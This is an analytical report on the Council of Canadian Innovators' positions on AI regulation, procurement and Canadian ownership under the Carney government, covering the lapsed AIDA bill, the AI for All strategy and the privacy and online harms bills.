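# The Council of Canadian Innovators and AI policy under the Carney government

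## The council, the failed AI bill and the new minister

The Council of Canadian Innovators (CCI) is a business council that lobbies governments for technology companies headquartered in Canada. Artificial intelligence has been one of its main issues since 2023. In January 2025 the country's proposed law on high-impact AI systems, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), died in Parliament. In May the new prime minister, Mark Carney, gave AI its own minister, the former broadcaster Evan Solomon. The Carney government published a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. CCI had firm views on what should replace the bill and what the strategy should contain, and most of those views follow from who its members are.

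### Who CCI speaks for

Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry, and the investor John Ruffolo started CCI in 2015, according to *Patrick Searle to lead the CCI after Benjamin Bergen’s departure* (McIntyre, 2025). BetaKit's *Building the 21st century business council*, written in CCI's own voice, traces the idea to a speech at an event Ruffolo hosted. The speaker told the heads of Canadian scale-ups (companies past the start-up stage that are growing quickly in sales and staff) that their competitors were already lobbying governments and that coming policy decisions would hurt them. By this account, the executives organized within a week. This founding legend flatters CCI, but it does explain why the council's members are chief executives and founders. Early members included the heads of Shopify and Hootsuite.

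CCI began with 16 companies and had more than 175 by the end of 2025, according to McIntyre's *Benjamin Bergen named new head of CVCA after months-long search* (2025). BetaKit's *CCI president Benjamin Bergen leaves to lead CVCA* reports that CCI also helped launch a think tank, Canadian SHIELD, and a for-profit lobbying firm, Signa Strategies.

All of CCI's members have their headquarters in Canada. Other business groups have broader memberships. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing to MPs about AIDA, described members in telecommunications, finance, insurance, retail and manufacturing as well as digital technology, and some industry associations also include the Canadian arms of foreign technology firms. Such an association can easily ask for more AI investment or simpler rules, but it would find it harder to ask Ottawa to buy from Canadian companies first, because some of its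 own members would lose sales. CCI does not have that problem. It also has little reason to welcome an American company opening a laboratory in Toronto, since its members would then compete with a richer rival for the same engineers.

Laurent Carbonneau, then CCI's director of policy and research, gave the economic version of this argument to the House of Commons human resources committee on 1 November 2023. CCI had 150 member companies at the time, with more than 52,000 employees. Carbonneau told the MPs that technology companies succeed because they own patents that shut out rivals, control large amounts of data, and run products that become more useful as more people use them. Each advantage reinforces itself, so a few firms take most of the market. He expected AI to follow the same pattern because it depends heavily on patents and data. He argued that a country that wants lasting gains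 from AI should therefore grow some of the winning firms at home.

Carbonneau's main evidence was a claim that foreign entities, including Uber, Meta and Alphabet, owned nearly 75% of the intellectual property rights generated through the federal government's AI strategy. CCI has often relied on this figure, though Carbonneau named no source for it in the opening statement. It measures the share of rights owned, and most patents earn little, so the share of eventual profits that left Canada could be higher or lower. If the figure is even roughly right, Canadian taxpayers paid for research whose legal ownership mostly ended up outside Canada.

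CCI usually calls its remedy ownership. The broader idea is value capture, which means keeping the profits, patents, data and control that come from a technology. Value capture differs from adoption, which is the use of AI by businesses and public bodies, whoever made it. Carbonneau wanted both. According to the same statement, 48% of Canadian companies reported not using AI, compared with fewer than 36% in the United States, and Canada risked becoming a late adopter "with little domestic capacity". The MP Michael Coteau asked whether CCI's members benefited from public spending on AI research. Carbonneau replied that they "absolutely" did, but complained that Canadians as a whole got too little back for it. CCI's members would be the first to gain if Canada captured more of that value.

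### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

AIDA was one of three acts in Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022. The other two would have rewritten private-sector privacy law and set up a tribunal to go with it. As the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explained in *The Dawn of AI Law*, AIDA would have required anyone responsible for an AI system to work out whether it was "high-impact" and, if so, to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether those measures worked. Blakes, another law firm, noted that the act would also have created an AI and data commissioner to help the minister enforce it, and an offence of making available or using a system likely to cause serious harm. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a company reading it in 2022 could not tell whether most of it applied to its products.

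In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, sent MPs amendments meant to fix this. The accompanying guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the minister's department, listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether a person gets a service, at what price and in what order
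- the use of biometric information to identify people or judge their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which other rules already covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

Cabinet could have added classes to the list or removed them. Duties would have scaled with risk, so a low-risk use within a listed class would have required little work. They would have applied only once a system went on the market or into use, exempting research and development. AIDA would not have governed the government's own use of AI, but it would have covered commercial systems sold to police forces, courts and hospitals.

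None of this became law. The House of Commons approved Bill C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to the industry committee, which held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). MPs were reviewing the text clause by clause (Gowling WLG, 2025) when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament. Prorogation ends the session and, with it, every bill that has not received Royal Assent, the final step in making a law. The law firm Fasken (2025) counted three major digital bills lost that day.

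### What CCI wanted from the bill

It would be easy to assume that a technology lobby was glad to see AIDA go. CCI's record from 2023 points the other way.

Carbonneau's appearance before the human resources committee shows this well, partly because the committee was studying AI and jobs, not AIDA. The other witnesses came from the Canadian Labour Congress, the OECD and Statistics Canada. Carbonneau's views on regulation came out in answers to questions, recorded in the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2023). Bonita Zarrillo, an MP on the committee, asked how workers could protect their ideas once a machine could copy and sell them. Carbonneau admitted having no complete answer, then pointed to Bill C-27 as a framework under which later regulations could deal with such problems. Carbonneau also thought that the countries that did well in AI would be those whose people accepted its use.

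Another MP, Tracy Gray, asked about the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had issued that week. Carbonneau had only glanced at it, but called it "a pretty impressive suite of measures" and, broadly, very good. Carbonneau noted in particular the work on standards and the audits of large language models that might affect national security, and said the order went further than Canada's framework did at the time. This reaction suggests that Carbonneau did not object to AI regulation as such.

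CCI was concerned about Canada's rules differing from those of other countries. Gray asked whether Canada should harmonize its rules with other countries, and Carbonneau answered "Absolutely, yes". The Canadian market is too small to sustain an AI company for long, so CCI's members have to sell abroad almost from the start. If Canadian rules match those of the European Union and the United States, a company can build one version of its product for all three markets. Rules unique to Canada would cost it money without opening any significant new market. For the same reason, CCI tolerates fairly demanding rules, provided that larger economies have them too.

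CCI had set out its fuller position six weeks earlier in *A Roadmap for Responsible AI Leadership in Canada*. The paper's most striking request was that the government write the regulations in 12 months, instead of the two years it planned to take after the bill passed (Hemmadi, 2023, *Tech lobby group says Ottawa’s AI regulation needs to come faster*). Carbonneau argued that waiting did more damage than the rules would, because a company unsure of its obligations could find it "comically easy" to leave for the United States. A rollout of about three years "would be bad", Carbonneau said in the Ottawa Business Journal's *Canadian tech organization urges ‘responsible’ approach to AI regulation*.

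The rest of the paper was about how the rules should work. CCI borrowed two ideas from the European Union's AI Act, then still in preparation. One was a sliding scale of duties, with few for a company using AI in games and many for one whose system decides who gets credit. The other was the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new use of AI while working out the limits with the authorities. CCI also wanted industry standards instead of regulation wherever they would achieve the same result sooner. According to BetaKit, it also asked for lenient enforcement at first, while companies learned the rules, and for simple ways to have Canadian compliance recognized abroad.

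Some of the proposals had more to do with public trust than with company costs. CCI suggested that AIDA open with a preamble listing the protections it gave citizens, such as those against biased outputs, and that Parliament appoint an independent technology and science officer to advise MPs and the public. Carbonneau also made the case for the officer to the human resources committee, comparing the post to the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who gives MPs independent analysis of public finances. A business lobby gives up little by supporting such proposals, but they fit the general argument, since Carbonneau held that Canada could not have an AI industry unless people believed that rules protected them.

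CCI wanted AIDA in force quickly but offered no line-by-line changes to the text. Carbonneau told Hemmadi that the group was waiting to see the government's own amendments. Those arrived in November and moved in CCI's direction on at least two points. Obligations would scale with risk, and key definitions would follow those of the OECD and the EU. CCI's position is therefore best described as support for a law of this type, with the details still open.

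CCI's co-founder, Balsillie, wanted something quite different. On 31 October 2023, the day before Carbonneau testified, Balsillie told the industry committee that "AIDA needs to be scrapped completely". In the statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Balsillie objected that AIDA lacked an independent expert regulator and gave people no right to contest AI decisions about their insurance, credit or school admission, not that it would burden business. Balsillie also rejected the claim that privacy and AI rules hold back innovation, and blamed it on lobbyists whose profits depend on surveillance. In March 2024 Balsillie joined civil society groups in OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, as founder of another organization, the Centre for Digital Rights. The groups reminded MPs that there were "no trophies for coming first". CCI had argued almost the reverse, that Canada should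 be among the first countries with a trusted framework so that it could become known as a leader in responsible AI.

Balsillie mentioned CCI to the committee only in a list of his credentials, so his call to scrap the act should not count as the council's policy. Both he and the council held that good rules help Canadian companies. They disagreed over whether a weak act soon was better than a strong one later, and in the end Canada passed neither.

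### A minister for AI and new leaders at CCI

Solomon took office as minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation on 13 May 2025, two weeks after winning the riding of Toronto Centre in a first run for Parliament. AI had previously fallen largely under the industry portfolio, which now went to Mélanie Joly (Karadeglija, *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister*, 2025). The minister who wanted to regulate AI had therefore also been the minister for the industry. Solomon would now represent AI in cabinet, but many of the powers that CCI cared about, such as industrial policy, stayed with other ministers. Solomon did receive one spending body, the federal development agency for southern Ontario (Government of Canada, *The Honourable Evan Solomon*, 2025).

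The Liberal election platform gave some idea of what the new minister's job was for. The party promised to build data centres quickly, give small and medium-sized businesses a tax credit for adopting AI, do more to turn the work of Canada's AI institutes into products, and keep Canadian intellectual property in the country. The last promise was close to CCI's own position. Regulation hardly featured in the campaign, apart from a promise to criminalize distributing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, complained that without a transparent mandate nobody could tell what the minister would do.

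Solomon then named four priorities: scaling up the Canadian AI industry, spreading adoption, building public trust, and AI sovereignty. CCI had been asking for the first three in some form since 2023. The fourth means Canadian control over AI, but people disagree about whether that depends on where the data is stored, who owns the company, or whose law applies. An American firm's data centre in Ontario would keep data in Canada but would not be Canadian-owned, and CCI's members have a direct interest in which definition the government picks.

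CCI announced a change of leadership in December 2025, about seven months after Solomon took office. Benjamin Bergen, who had run CCI from the start, left to head the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association, which represents more than 350 investment firms. His first day there was 5 January 2026. Patrick Searle, who had been at CCI since 2017 and was most recently its head of corporate affairs, became chief executive. Dana O'Born became its first chief strategy officer, whose tasks included national strategies for data governance and intellectual property, and Carbonneau was promoted to vice-president of policy. Searle's early priorities included a Canadian response to the new US national security strategy, which treats intellectual property, data ownership and cloud infrastructure as critical assets. CCI's membership was also expanding to include companies that make neither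 software nor hardware. Balsillie now called CCI "a 21st-century business council for Canada" and no longer just a technology lobby.

Bergen kept a seat on CCI's board, but it is safer not to treat Bergen's 2026 statements on AI policy as CCI's view. Bergen told BetaKit that the association's role "is to help its members get superior returns", and saw that work as closely tied to CCI's because stronger Canadian companies make better investments. That will often be true, but an investor can make a large profit by selling a Canadian AI company to an American buyer, and CCI would count the same sale as a loss.

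## What should replace the failed AI bill

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at an Ottawa event organized by the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, he argued that international limits on AI had not worked, that the United States and China did not want any, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. He said his own regulatory work would focus on data protection and privacy.

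In the speech, Solomon said Bill C-27 was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it, and that regulation would come in steps. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that he dismissed the idea of consulting 5,000 people and then devising a purely Canadian solution. In Paris the same week, he said he feared "unconstrained development without any ethics and values".

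"Not gone" could have meant anything from reintroducing the same bill to borrowing a few of its clauses. Solomon narrowed the possibilities on 24 September 2025. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy* that the government was planning a new privacy law and would not revive AIDA wholesale.

By the following spring, Solomon sounded firmer. The massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had raised questions about how OpenAI responds to signs of danger in its users' messages. Solomon told senators on 14 April 2026 that he had demanded that OpenAI set up direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and give the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies AI risks, access to its safety protocols. A senator asked whether Canada would have enforceable standards or let organizations define their own. "We will not rely simply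 on self-regulation", Solomon answered, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But he wanted the institute's assessment of OpenAI before deciding what rules to apply. He also pointed to a voluntary code of conduct with 48 signatories, including IBM, Telus and Cohere.

### The trust measures in AI for All

AI for All followed on 4 June. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust the "north star", largely for economic reasons. The government cited a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and argued that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. CCI had made the same argument in 2023.

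The government promised new privacy and online safety laws, and $50 million for the AI Safety Institute to track risks, do technical research and evaluate models. It would create a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products, and renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's work on AI. Companies could then use common standards to test their systems and sell them abroad. The government also promised to work on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content.

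These measures did not include a successor to AIDA, although the government acknowledged that AI would make "consequential decisions" in hiring, lending, health care and public services. AIDA would have covered much the same uses. Voluntary certification can reward a company that tests its hiring software for bias, but it does nothing about companies that never apply.

### The privacy and online harms bills

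Solomon introduced the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It is the third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy law for businesses, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) says the bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, set up a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and strengthen enforcement and penalties. The firm's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the bill contains no AI legislation like AIDA.

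It does reach some AI systems indirectly. The law firm Torkin Manes expects that companies will have to be more open about automated decisions and give people a way to challenge them, which could change how companies design and document their systems. This partly answers Balsillie's complaint that AIDA gave people no right to contest decisions about their credit or insurance.

A right to challenge a decision relies on the affected person to act, while AIDA's main duty would have fallen on those responsible for the system. Suppose a company sells software that wrongly screens out older job applicants. AIDA would have required those responsible to look for biased output and reduce it, whether or not anyone complained. If the main safeguard is a right to challenge, a rejected applicant first has to suspect that something went wrong. Most probably won't, because they cannot see how the software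 treated everyone else.

C-36 was still at first reading in late August, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The online harms bill, C-34, has moved faster. Most attention has gone to its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, the headline of The Canadian Press' *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026). The bill also covers major AI chatbots, whose operators would owe users a duty of care and would have to implement a child-friendly digital safety plan that satisfies a new regulator. It requires protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence as well, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

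Some opponents of this part thought it went too far. In March, before the government tabled the bill, a witness told the House of Commons industry committee (2026) that adding chatbots to online harms law was "ill-conceived". The earlier online harms proposal had exempted private messages and had not required companies to monitor users proactively. The witness argued that covering chatbots would mean removing those privacy protections. This is a serious difficulty because a company cannot respond to a suicidal user without a system that examines what the user types.

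By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on C-34 and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. C-36 probably matters more to most of CCI's members, because few scale-ups run a major chatbot but nearly all hold personal data.

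### CCI's position and the case for clear rules

CCI welcomed the change of direction in June 2025. Bergen, still its president, told BetaKit that adoption would raise productivity but that Canada would gain more if its own companies became leading vendors of AI. "We need to ensure that Canadians own this technology", Bergen said. Bergen said very little about regulation and did not address privacy law, which had just become the minister's priority, or standards, enforcement and foreign alignment, on which CCI had held definite views in 2023. Bergen also did not call for an end to AI regulation, so CCI's welcome is not evidence that it had reversed its earlier support for a law.

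The economics of a scale-up help explain how CCI could support AIDA in 2023 and also welcome a minister who wanted less regulation. Compliance costs are largely fixed. If a law required every AI vendor to hire two specialists and pay for an outside test, at $400,000 a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $8 million in sales but 0.005% for one with $8 billion. The larger company would pay more in total because it has more products to check, but it is unlikely to pay a thousand times more. Heavy rules can therefore protect the foreign giants that CCI's members compete with.

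A short law can still be expensive to comply with. If it only tells companies to take "reasonable" steps against bias, a small vendor has to guess what a regulator will later accept. It may pay lawyers for an opinion, build more safeguards than it needs, or stay out of lending and health care. AIDA had this problem at first because it left "high-impact" undefined, and C-34 has it too. Law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticized the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary asked the heritage committee to name in the bill the features that safety plans must address, such as addictive design and recommender systems. MediaPolicy.ca observed that companies would then know from the first day what the regulator expected.

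The scale-up also has to persuade its customers. A hospital that wants software to sort urgent cases usually cannot inspect the model itself. It can buy from a famous American company and rely on that company's reputation and legal department, or it can take a chance on a Canadian firm with 60 employees. Credible rules give the smaller firm a public standard it can show the hospital it meets. Without them, each hospital may write its own questionnaire, and the vendor could face dozens of private standards.

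Dropping AIDA spared CCI's members the fixed costs of compliance but did little to reduce uncertainty or reassure nervous buyers. The certification programme might do both, and it fits CCI's earlier preference for industry standards. Much will depend on the price of a certificate and whether buyers outside Canada accept it. If they don't, exporters will pay for both a Canadian test and a foreign one.

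Alignment with other countries has also become harder to define. In 2023 Carbonneau could treat matching the European Union and the United States as one task. Solomon now says the US government does not want constraints, and the witness before the industry committee said that some European countries, including France, had slowly backed away from risk-based regulation. A Canadian company that sells in the EU must still follow the EU's AI Act whatever Ottawa does, so the lack of a Canadian law does little to reduce its obligations there. A company that sells mainly to Americans has more to gain from light rules at home. CCI has an interest in both kinds of company.

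### Businesses that want an AI law

Adithya Rao, an investment director at the federally funded AI cluster Scale AI, was more specific than Bergen, writing after Solomon's speech that a shift from regulation to adoption was "exactly what Canada’s AI ecosystem needed".

Mike Murchison disagreed about the law, but not about adoption. He runs Ada, a Toronto company whose customer-service software Solomon had cited as an example of how government could cut waiting times. In a memo for Build Canada, a pro-business policy platform, Murchison blamed Canada's slow progress on risk aversion in business and government. But he wanted Ottawa to reintroduce Bill C-27, with new provisions to treat AI as a public good and widen access to it. He also called for stricter transparency about the government's own AI systems.

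TECHNATION, an association of domestic and global technology companies, welcomed AI for All and then told the government that Canada "cannot rely on a strategy alone". It argued that other jurisdictions had already moved ahead and that investors needed lasting certainty. It asked for a proportionate, risk-based AI framework that would work alongside foreign rules. It also wanted privacy law to align with international standards and give small and medium-sized companies ways to comply according to their level of risk.

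These requests closely resemble CCI's from 2023, although TECHNATION also represents foreign companies. TECHNATION differs from the government in insisting that AI oversight stay separate from privacy law, whereas Solomon has made a privacy bill his main tool for dealing with automated decisions.

### Objections to the lighter approach

On the day the government published AI for All, Ha (2026) noted in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the strategy set numerical job targets but was vague about protection. Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The government could fairly reply that it tabled both promised bills within two weeks. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial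 Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 an important first step but said its effectiveness depended on how the details were worked out.

The bills do not settle what should replace the failed AI bill. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argued in *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that many of the advertised gains, including the right to have data deleted and the protection of children's information, only restate existing law. Geist (2026) calculated that C-36 requires so many steps before it takes effect that Canadians are unlikely to see substantive reform until 2030 or later. If that is right, companies will spend the years of fastest AI adoption under a privacy law written before modern AI existed. The government wants to raise adoption steeply in the same period, so more people will be subject to automated decisions before the new protections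 arrive.

The government's plan to teach all Canadians about AI cannot fill that gap. Training may help a user spot a chatbot's fabricated answer, but it doesn't give a loan applicant access to the data behind a bank's refusal. The government presents literacy and legal protection as complements, and it can argue that leaving details to regulations makes them easier to update as the technology changes. But businesses and citizens cannot yet know what those regulations will require.

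Critics also doubt that Ottawa consults the right people. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto, reviewed public records of the consultations on Bill C-27. He found that the Trudeau government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups (85% of the total), 28 academic organizations and nine civil society groups, BetaKit reported. People who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty AI system rarely have a lobbyist, so this imbalance could easily leave their problems out of the law.

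A government that wants workable rules has to talk to the companies that will apply them, and we cannot tell from a count of participants whose advice prevailed. Murchison and Rao show that businesses do not all give the same advice. For AI for All, the government says it received more than 11,000 submissions, including some from workers, students and community leaders, and that it heard from labour and environmental groups. That is more than twice the 5,000 participants in the consultation Solomon had mocked a year earlier. The consultation gave a wider range of people a chance to speak, but organizations such as CCI can also follow a bill through committee and regulation for years, which very few of the people who made submissions will do.

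## The case for Canadian ownership and government buying

In May 2026, an MP asked CCI where the limits on AI should lie. Daniel Perry, its director of federal affairs, said he wanted "some basic guardrails" and compared them to speed limits, but did not name any. He was much more specific about what governments should buy and from whom. CCI's requests to the Carney government have mostly been about government purchasing and who owns the companies, patents and data behind AI products.

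### What CCI asked for

CCI released *A Mandate to Innovate* on 6 May 2025, a week before Solomon took office. It made recommendations to 12 ministries and drew on feedback from 150 technology chief executives, according to Decoder's *CCI urges Ottawa to make innovation a cabinet priority*. Digital Journal's *New report to federal cabinet* (2025) reported that CCI wanted the government to become the best customer of Canadian companies and to create an independent innovation agency that would work at the pace of business. The requests went well beyond AI. CCI justified them by arguing that national sovereignty depends on economic competitiveness, according to Entrevestor's *CIC calls on feds to prioritize innovation*.

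The requests on AI itself came that autumn. On 31 October the Council of Canadian Innovators (2025) announced that it had sent formal recommendations to the AI Strategy Task Force, the group advising Solomon. Perry later summed them up for the House of Commons industry committee in three points: help Canadian firms grow at home, build sovereign AI infrastructure, and concentrate on valuable applications in industries where Canada is already strong. Together with *A Mandate to Innovate* and CCI's testimony to two parliamentary committees, they cover five areas:

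- procurement: governments should be the first customers for Canadian AI products, and should judge how Canadian a service is by the supplier's research and intellectual property in Canada, its control and management, and who controls the data
- intellectual property and data: Ottawa should consider intellectual property in every purchase and innovation programme, set up an "innovation asset bank" to generate and defend Canadian rights, and give Canadian companies access to good public data, such as geospatial and agricultural data
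- capital: growing companies need easier access to money at home, and Ottawa should judge foreign investment by the patents, data and lasting value Canada keeps, not by the sum invested
- talent: Canada should compete aggressively with the United States for skilled people and reform immigration
- compute: Canada needs its own computing and cloud capacity so that companies and public bodies depend less on foreign platforms and foreign legal systems

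Procurement is the easiest of these to start on because governments already have the budgets. Perry put purchases by all Canadian governments at about 14% of GDP. Only a small part of that can go to AI, but even one federal contract would make a noticeable difference to a scale-up with $8 million in sales.

All the procurement requests depend on deciding which companies are Canadian. Perry suggested looking at where the management team is, where the intellectual property sits and where the profits go. These tests can conflict, since a company might have its executives in Toronto, its patents in an American holding company and most of its shares held by Californian investors. After the November 2025 budget, Perry complained that Canada "still lacks that clear definition of what constitutes a sovereign Canadian company", according to Research Money's *Economic sovereignty and supporting Canadian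 businesses must be top priorities*.

In December CCI presented the issue as more urgent. It read the new US national security strategy as a sign that Washington now put "strategic dominance and control" ahead of continental partnership. According to Research Money's *The Short Report* (2025), CCI asked Carney to meet domestic scale-ups and "national champions" as soon as possible to plan a sovereign industrial strategy.

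### How the requests reached the minister

Solomon's department consulted the public from 1 to 31 October 2025. Its questions included how to help Canadian AI companies grow and how to strengthen the country's computing, data and cloud infrastructure. At the same time, the 28 members of the Task Force, including CCI's Bergen, consulted their own networks and wrote memos. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, the industry department's list of members, puts Bergen in the group on "scaling our champions and attracting investment", with the investor Patrick Pichette and two leaders of the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab.

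Bergen argued in his memo that Canada's first AI strategy had focused "heavily" on research and "too little" on commercialization. According to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, he wanted the next strategy to focus on applications, where Canada already had some advantages. He also asked for computing and cloud services under full Canadian legal control, with domestic technology at every level. He wanted Ottawa to push back against foreign laws that let other governments demand information about Canadians.

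In *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say*, Hemmadi (2026) reports that Bergen thought Canada could get this infrastructure built by having federal and provincial governments act as anchor customers, committing early to buy a large share of the capacity. A company with such a contract can borrow against it to build the data centre. The capacity was to be "as Canadian as possible", which leaves room for American chips.

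Simon Ahdoot, who runs the Canadian computing company Hypertec, gave the industry committee a good reason to concentrate on applications. He described AI as five layers: power, data centres, computing, models and applications. Companies selling applications ultimately pay for the other four, and nobody yet knows which applications will succeed. Many of CCI's members could compete in applications without training a giant model of their own.

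Several other advisers shared Bergen's view that Ottawa should buy Canadian. Sonia Sennik of Creative Destruction Lab wanted the government to be a "strategic first customer" instead of handing out grants. Cari Covent, a technology executive, proposed giving priority to AI tools made and owned by Canadian firms. Pichette went furthest, asking for contracts worth more than $1 billion each for Cohere, the Toronto developer of language models. Pichette's firm is a major investor in Cohere, as Hemmadi (2026) pointed out in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*.

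The advisers disagreed more about foreign companies. Adam Keating, who runs the software company CoLab, wanted "aggressive incentives" for firms such as OpenAI to build data centres in Canada. The data centres would add computing power quickly, but they would belong to the companies whose dominance worries CCI.

Civil society groups objected to the whole process. In an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), they asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026 and make the Task Force more representative. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the letter led to a rival public consultation. The groups had a point about procurement. Executives and investors know a lot about why governments fail to buy from small companies, but they are poor judges of how much extra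 taxpayers should pay for a Canadian product, because some of them would receive the money.

When AI for All came out in June 2026, Solomon said it would "ensure more of the value is created here at home" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). This resembles CCI's position, but a foreign company can still own value created in Canada.

### Why CCI puts ownership ahead of adoption

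Bergen's claim to BetaKit that selling AI tools brings "even more economic benefits" than adopting them rests on several steps.

Suppose an insurer buys software that halves the time needed to process a claim. It saves money at first, but once its rivals buy the same software, competition passes much of the saving on to customers through lower premiums. The vendor is in a better position because it has already paid to develop the software and can sell it to a second insurer at little extra cost. If it has the advantages in patents and data that Carbonneau described in 2023, it can keep charging a high price for years. The profits go to its owners, and the company will probably spend some of them on research near its head office.

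Bergen extended this argument in October 2025, telling the House of Commons science and research committee that companies do research only if they expect to profit from it, and that they can't profit if someone else owns the resulting ideas. Ottawa spends about $4 billion a year on its main research tax credit, yet Canadian business does too little research. Luc Sirois, Quebec's chief innovation officer, told the same committee that research spending as a share of GDP had fallen by 32% in Canada since 2000 but risen by 32% across the OECD. He added that Canadian tax support was already more generous than Europe's. Both points fit Bergen's view that a lack of subsidies is not Canada's main problem, but they don't show that weak ownership is the cause.

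Bergen used electric-vehicle battery plants to illustrate the difference. Public money helped foreign companies build factories in Ontario. The plants bring good jobs, but Bergen said they put Canada in the supply chain and not the "value chain", because the owners of the technology keep most of the value. He also complained that the federal government had agreed to buy a radar system from Australia for roughly $4 billion to $6 billion without considering two Ottawa firms that had received $30 million in public research money and, he said, had solved "that exact problem". The committee heard only his side, and a successful research project can still be years away from a working radar.

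Bergen's evidence on the value of ideas comes largely from the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. He said intangible assets such as patents and data make up about 90% of these companies' value. This figure covers only companies that have already succeeded. Most start-ups never reach that level, and the figure doesn't measure how likely a Canadian one is to do so.

The gains from adoption are less dramatic but reach far more companies. Solomon has claimed that AI adoption could raise Canada's GDP by up to 8%. Even a 1% gain in a roughly $3 trillion economy would be $30 billion a year, more than the annual sales of any Canadian software company. Bergen's "even more" is therefore doubtful for the country as a whole. It is more plausible if he means that a successful vendor makes more from AI than any one of its customers.

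### A $10 million contract

A hypothetical example shows how much a vendor's ownership matters. Suppose a federal department pays $10 million for software that sorts and answers routine letters. It can choose a foreign-owned vendor with engineers abroad, a foreign-owned vendor with engineers in Canada, or a Canadian-owned vendor. All three offer the same quality at the same price and rent servers from an American cloud company. The figures exclude taxes.

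| | Foreign-owned, engineers abroad | Foreign-owned, engineers in Canada | Canadian-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in Canada | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Wages abroad | $4 million | none | none |
| American cloud services | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Other costs in Canada | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Profit | $2 million, abroad | $2 million, abroad | $2 million, in Canada |
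| Money that stays in Canada | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |

Where the engineers work makes the largest difference. Moving them to Canada keeps another $4 million in the country, while switching to a Canadian owner keeps another $2 million. A government that mainly wants jobs could therefore get most of the benefit from a foreign company that employs engineers in Canada. Counting all the wages as a benefit also overstates the gain, since good engineers who lose this contract will usually find other work.

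The profit matters more to CCI because of the sales that can follow. Suppose the vendor patents a new way of routing letters and then sells the product to the German and Australian governments for $30 million. If it keeps the same 20% margin, the owner earns another $6 million. A foreign parent would receive that profit even though Canada's first contract helped pay for the invention. Perry told MPs that foreign buyers often begin by asking CCI's members whether they sell to the Canadian government and, if not, why not. A first contract at home could therefore help a Canadian vendor win contracts abroad.

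Data is different, because the department can decide in the contract who may use its letters to improve the software. It could forbid a Canadian vendor from reusing them or allow a foreign one to do so, so a well-written clause would control their use better than Canadian ownership would.

The example also suggests a limit on how much extra Canada should pay. If the Canadian vendor costs $2 million more to run, it has to charge $12 million to make the same profit. The country then uses $2 million more in labour and other resources to get the same service, which cancels the benefit of keeping the $2 million profit. If the extra cost is any higher, the case for the Canadian bid depends on later sales or on security. Many first contracts do not lead to large exports, so a department should not assume that this one will.

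Even if the bet succeeds, the vendor may not stay Canadian. Sam Ramadori, another member of the Task Force, described how hard it was to sell to Canadian customers while running the Montreal start-up BrainBox AI, which the American company Trane Technologies bought in January 2025. Carbonneau told the industry committee that too many scale-ups "get bought out and move to the States". More government contracts might make owners less eager to sell their companies, but they also make those companies more attractive to buyers. If Ottawa pays extra for Canadian ownership, it should probably ask for something in return in case the owner changes, such as a permanent licence to use the software.

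### Where the data is and whose law applies

Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie told the industry committee that Ottawa had awarded $3.2 billion in digital service contracts over the previous year. He said half went to foreign companies or their subsidiaries, and half of the local contracts involved programming on foreign platforms. If both shares are by value, about $800 million went to Canadian suppliers for work that didn't involve programming on foreign platforms.

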